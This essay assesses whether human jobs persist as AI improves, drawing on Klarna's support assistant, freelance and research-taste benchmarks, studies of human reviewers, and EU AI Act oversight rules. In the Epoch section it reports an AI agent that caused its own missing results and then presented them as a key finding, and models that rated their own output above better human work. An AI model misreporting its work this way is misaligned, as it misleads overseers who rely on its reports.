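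In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost, which had lowered quality. He said it would now invest in human support because customers should know that "there will be always a human if you want". PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the company was testing home-based staff who choose when to log in, as Uber drivers do, and hoped they would replace the few thousand agents it used through contractors.

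Many news outlets took this as an admission that the AI had failed. Siemiatkowski said they were wrong and that Klarna was giving the AI more of the work, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. CX Dive reported that he told a podcast the AI would answer the easy questions while human help became a "VIP experience". He also said he wanted to cut both headcount and outsourcing in the long run. The new hires were meant to replace a larger group of outside workers.

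By early 2026 the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents, according to Sacra. That February, CX Foundation (2026) reported Siemiatkowski's view that AI will not fully replace human customer service, which puts him at odds with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He also said nobody at Klarna had lost their job, because the company had outsourced less and not replaced people who left. But outsourcing less left contractors with less work for their own staff. Like the Postal Service's temporary keyers, the people handling exceptions had the least protection.

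Klarna's first figures equated two-thirds of its chats with the work of 700 people, so the exceptions, the remaining third, would need about 350 people if each chat took the same time. A year later Klarna still used a few thousand outsourced agents. Its totals do not show whether the chats that reached a person took several times as long or the agents spent most of their time on other work, such as telephone calls.

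The slow growth since then is the best evidence for the escalation claim. Language models improved greatly between early 2024 and early 2026, while the work Klarna credits to its assistant grew by about a fifth. The figures come from one company, which was preparing to go public and had reasons to advertise both its savings and its service.

Siemiatkowski's reasons for keeping people support the argument less well. He talked about the brand and what customers want, and hardly at all about problems the AI could not solve. A customer who asks for a person when the software could have helped is not an exception. Such requests can last a long time, as demand for human chess players has, or fade, as they did when telephone subscribers got used to dialing. A company that calls human help a VIP service does not expect most customers to use it.

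### Paid freelance projects

The claim about judgment is harder to test because open-ended work has no answer key. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, gave the same briefs to AI agents, and asked people whether each agent's result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Nearly half of the failures fell short of professional quality, and more than a third were incomplete or malformed.

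In November 2026 Anthropic reported a success rate of 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model. The same table listed Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21 percent each, so one new model had roughly doubled the best score.

Clients would still need a person for nearly 59 percent of such projects, down from 97.5 percent a year earlier. If a freelancer needs the usual time to complete a failed project, the number of projects would have to grow by about 66 percent to keep the same number of freelancers busy. Clients also have to work out which projects failed, because the agents submit both good and bad work.

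### Choosing experiments

Researchers often name taste, their sense of which problems and experiments are worth the effort, as the part of their job that AI will not take over. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the part of taste that concerns experiments, using eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a model. AI models attempted all eight, and 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations like OpenAI and Google DeepMind attempted at least one each. The models and experts described experiments without writing any code, and a separate coding agent ran them on a single chip for up to 40 hours.

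The score compares how much computing each side needed to reach the same result. If the best expert attempt took 40 hours and a model's took 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its runs cost about $280, compared with $9,100 for an expert's. The best models' score has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Progress looks slower when measured only by the quality of the final result, which has doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up.

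These problems were easier to judge than most research, since each came with a quick and reliable score and nobody had to decide which problem deserved attention. To see how much the score mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four of the problems. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. At the recent rate of improvement, models would make up a loss of that size in only three or four months. But with four problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts always had the score, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done without it.

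Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions. It found none with a component that was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions contained nothing new either. Of those, 72 percent combined known methods, 20 percent tuned a known method and 8 percent modified one.

The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at deciding whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated an experiment, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments.

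### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met 65 percent of the standards that Epoch applies to employees. They count this as failure because the work on every task would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it.

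In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models. This is a problem for the claim that people will handle the cases agents escalate, because an agent that mistakes its own error for a finding has no reason to escalate it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reports that none of the newer models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings.

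The finding that no task met the standard should be read with caution. Epoch removes tasks from the test when AI can do them, so the remaining tasks will continue to be ones that AI fails. For example, it dropped a basic charting task after Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on most first tries, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. The best score also rose by 17 points in less than a month, assuming the two rounds are comparable.

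### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that a "growing chasm" separates AI's performance on tasks whose success is easy to verify from its performance on open-ended ones. There is good reason to expect a gap, because when a computer can score the result, developers can have a model try a task millions of times and reinforce whatever works, but nobody can score a research plan that way. In a first test by Kapoor and colleagues, AI agents attempted open-ended research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers.

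AI models also show a weakness in other tests of taste. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six models propose and rank experiments based on seven recent papers, and another program tried to run all 415. Three AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The experiments the models ranked highest were not clearly better than the ones they had written down first. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI proposals with the research that people later published. When the AI departed from the field's choices, experts judged its ideas less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that did the same.

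Anthropic asked experienced AI safety researchers which of two research proposals was better, and built a benchmark from 92 such pairs. It estimates that other human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for Claude Fable 5. Reaching the human figure took some work, since researchers' first impressions matched their colleagues' choices only 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. Employers may therefore have trouble identifying people with good judgment.

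There is good evidence that a gap exists but much weaker evidence that it is growing. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which people judge by eye, rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in 13 months. In TasteVal, withholding the score lowered the older and newer models' results by about the same proportion, so there was no sign that the gap had widened. Choosing which problems to work on is probably the safest part of the claim, because hardly anyone has shown a model doing it well.

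Picking good problems is a small part of most jobs. A research director who does it well may keep 50 AI agents busy, having once supervised five people. Models of bottleneck tasks suggest that such a director could become very well paid for a while, but they give no reason to expect many such directors.

### When a reviewer helps

Checking and approving AI's work looks like the safest role for large numbers of people, because the amount of checking grows with the amount of AI output, even if the AI rarely fails. Whether employers have reason to pay for this checking depends partly on whether the reviewer improves the result.

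Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The gap was about 0.23 standard deviations, a small to moderate loss. Losses were largest on decisions, such as spotting fake reviews, while combinations tended to gain on creating content. Combining the two improved results when people were better than the AI alone and worsened them when the AI was better.

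This pattern weakens the case for human reviewers, because each improvement in AI increases the number of tasks where adding a person makes the results worse. The evidence is limited, however, because the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, few involved creating content, and hardly any divided a job into parts and gave each part to the person or the AI, whichever did it better.

The arithmetic of the chess partner who overrules a good engine explains the pattern. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. The reviewer improves accuracy only if

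c ÷ w > a ÷ (1 − a)

When the AI is right 90 percent of the time, the reviewer must be more than 9 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one to reduce the number of mistakes. At 99 percent, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely. These thresholds apply when all mistakes are equally serious, and often they are not. A bank clerk who holds up a good payment causes an hour's delay, but one who lets a fraud through may lose the whole amount, so a reviewer who often objects wrongly can still be worth having.

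Newer studies with better AI fit the pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave difficult cases to 50 American doctors. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested about 1,300 members of the public on medical scenarios. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases, but people using them did so in about a third of cases or fewer, no better than people without them. Part of the loss occurred before the AI gave any advice, because some users left out important symptoms.

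Reviewers help most when they have information the AI lacks, like the clinical history that helped the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment. Agents that can read a company's email and files will have more of this kind of information than the software in any of these studies.

For now, replacing the reviewer with another AI also has problems. In Epoch's November test, the models preferred their own output to better work by people. A company that let a model approve its own drafts would miss the faults that Epoch's staff found. That supports employing human reviewers today. But developers can work on this flaw, while the human reviewer's job, like that of Bainbridge's plant operators, gets harder as the machine improves.

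### Output and authority

There can be reasons to put a person in charge even when that person doesn't improve the result. Someone could accept every finding by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone and still want a human judge to pass sentence, because the defendant is owed a decision by somebody who can answer for it. Companies and governments also need to be able to stop a system that goes wrong everywhere at once or pursues a goal its owners never wanted. Some choices, such as how much risk a city should accept from driverless cars, depend on people's values, so greater accuracy cannot settle them.

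Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives people authority over AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

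The EU postponed the requirement from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The one exception is AI that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although governments can waive this for police and border control. The work this rule creates grows in proportion to the number of matches. If a system produced 1,000 matches a day and two people each spent five minutes on every match, the checks would take 10,000 minutes, or the full day of 25 employees working 400 minutes each. For other systems, a single overseer may satisfy the law for a very large number of decisions.

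The studies of reviewers raise doubts about how well Article 14 will work, though they do not show that it is a mistake. The Act can make developers provide a stop button and a clear explanation, but it cannot give overseers the ability to see which answers are wrong. Telling people about automation bias may not cure it.

Authority over automated systems also requires far fewer people than checking their work. California's Department of Motor Vehicles used crash and incident reports to bar Waymo's entire fleet from the state's freeways in one decision. Its officials did not need to drive better than the cars to do this. This kind of control can last as long as governments insist on it, however good the software becomes, but it would employ a few hundred people, while driving employs millions.

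Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more people to work on controlling AI. Part of this is a forecast that companies will need people to get reliable results, and studies of reviewers can provide evidence against that. The rest depends on how much control societies decide to keep and how many people they are willing to pay to exercise it.

### Whether earlier machines are a fair guide

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. They accept that it may transform society but reject the idea that it will act like a separate species. On this view, the past is a fair guide. Earlier machines took over some tasks, people moved to others, and new occupations appeared. David Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had jobs that did not exist in 1940.

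The opposing argument is that every machine in that history could do only a narrow range of tasks. An automatic telephone exchange could not type a letter, so a young woman who would once have become an operator could work as a secretary instead. Dario Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI is a substitute for human labor in general more than for particular jobs. When users find a weakness, developers collect examples of it and train the next model on them. If he is right, the exceptions people handle now will become training data for later models, and those models could also do the new tasks that people would once have moved to.

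The older cases support Amodei on the exceptions. No program could handle the playpen or the left turn until programs began to learn from examples, and Motional trains its cars on the routes its remote staff have reviewed. The cases are weaker evidence about the new tasks, because none of those machines could have done them. Autor's 60 percent measures how often people found new work when machines could not do it, so it cannot settle who will do the new work this time.

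Jaffe and Sherburn's study gives a small example of new work. People or programs had to run the experiments, watch for leaked answers and look for cheating, and none of these jobs would have existed without advanced AI. AI models did most of the work in all three. An auditing model searched every run for cheating, and people confirmed the cases it flagged. In many earlier cases people did the new work first and machines took it over later, but here people handled the exceptions from the start.

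The other side's best reply is that AI's effects will arrive slowly. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the effects will come only as fast as people and organizations change. Klarna's modest growth since 2024 and the continued demand for radiologists fit this view. Delay matters much more to someone who is 50 than to someone choosing a career at 18. The delay may also shrink, since Kapoor and colleagues treat the obstacles as problems to solve. For example, they say AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and they treat this as a starting point for asking how to make the trials faster.
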